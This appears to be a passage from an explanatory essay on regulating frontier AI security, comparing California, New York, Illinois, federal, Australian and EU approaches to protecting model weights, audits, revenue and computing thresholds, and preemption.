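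On 10 November 2026, Australia proposed requiring security controls throughout a model's development and deployment. The proposal is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because companies would need actual controls, not just a plan. It would also protect weights before release, a period that the EU Act's definition may not cover. Its effect would depend on the final wording and on whether Australian officials could enforce it against developers that keep their weights abroad.

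### The case against mandatory duties

Critics of SB 1047 worried that it would hurt people with less money than the leading companies. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that it would harm open-source developers and academic research. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A security programme that costs $20 million a year (an invented figure) would take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% at one that earns $20 billion.

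The states' revenue threshold addresses this objection by leaving smaller companies out, but it doesn't make their models any safer. A well-funded start-up with no revenue could train a model as dangerous as Mythos 5 without having to write a security plan. Because the threshold uses the previous year's revenue, a company that grows very quickly can also be large for months before the full duties apply. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation might then be necessary. Lawmakers could instead require strong security for any model with a particular dangerous ability and help small developers pay for it, for example by giving them access to a secure public data centre.

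Rules can also lead developers to write good documents while their security remains poor. The law firm Akerman observes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. Illinois has tried to solve this by requiring yearly audits. The auditor can see unredacted documents, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to avoid upsetting it.

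A bigger limitation is that the Illinois auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which mostly means following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. The federal draft would test whether the framework is adequate, which would be more useful if the inspectors knew enough about security to judge it.

Companies that operate nationwide also complain about following different rules in each state. The Great American AI Act draft would override state AI laws for three years, as Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports. So far, the states' demands mostly don't contradict each other, which weakens the companies' complaint. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours, describes its security in detail and hires an auditor would satisfy nearly all the main requirements in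 all three states. Each state also lets developers meet its reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that its officials have approved.

The conflict could get worse if 20 more states pass laws, and a single federal rule would then be simpler. The existing state laws set no minimum security for weights, so Congress could replace them without lowering that standard. But blocking the states for three years would be a mistake if Congress then failed to enforce its own rules, because open-weight models can catch up with closed ones in about four months.

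Rules may also become outdated faster than lawmakers can update them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules. Singer and colleagues describe a similar dilemma, in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Gathering evidence first is sensible for risks that nobody understands well, but the need to guard weights is clearer than most. Past leaks already show what happens once strangers have the files, and evidence from another leak would come too late to protect that model.

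A fixed computing threshold can cover the wrong models. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. Many of those 200 will probably be far behind the frontier. A developer might also distil a dangerous model into a smaller one that falls below the threshold. An agency with the power to change the number could respond faster than a legislature. A federal executive order on frontier models already lets the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold for its voluntary scheme.

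A security duty also lasts longer if it names an attacker that the developer must stop, as the EU's Code does, and leaves the methods to the developer. A regulator could test the result by hiring ten professional hackers and giving them €1 million and several months to steal the weights. A successful theft would show that the security was inadequate, while a failed attempt would be some evidence that it worked, though a better team might still succeed.
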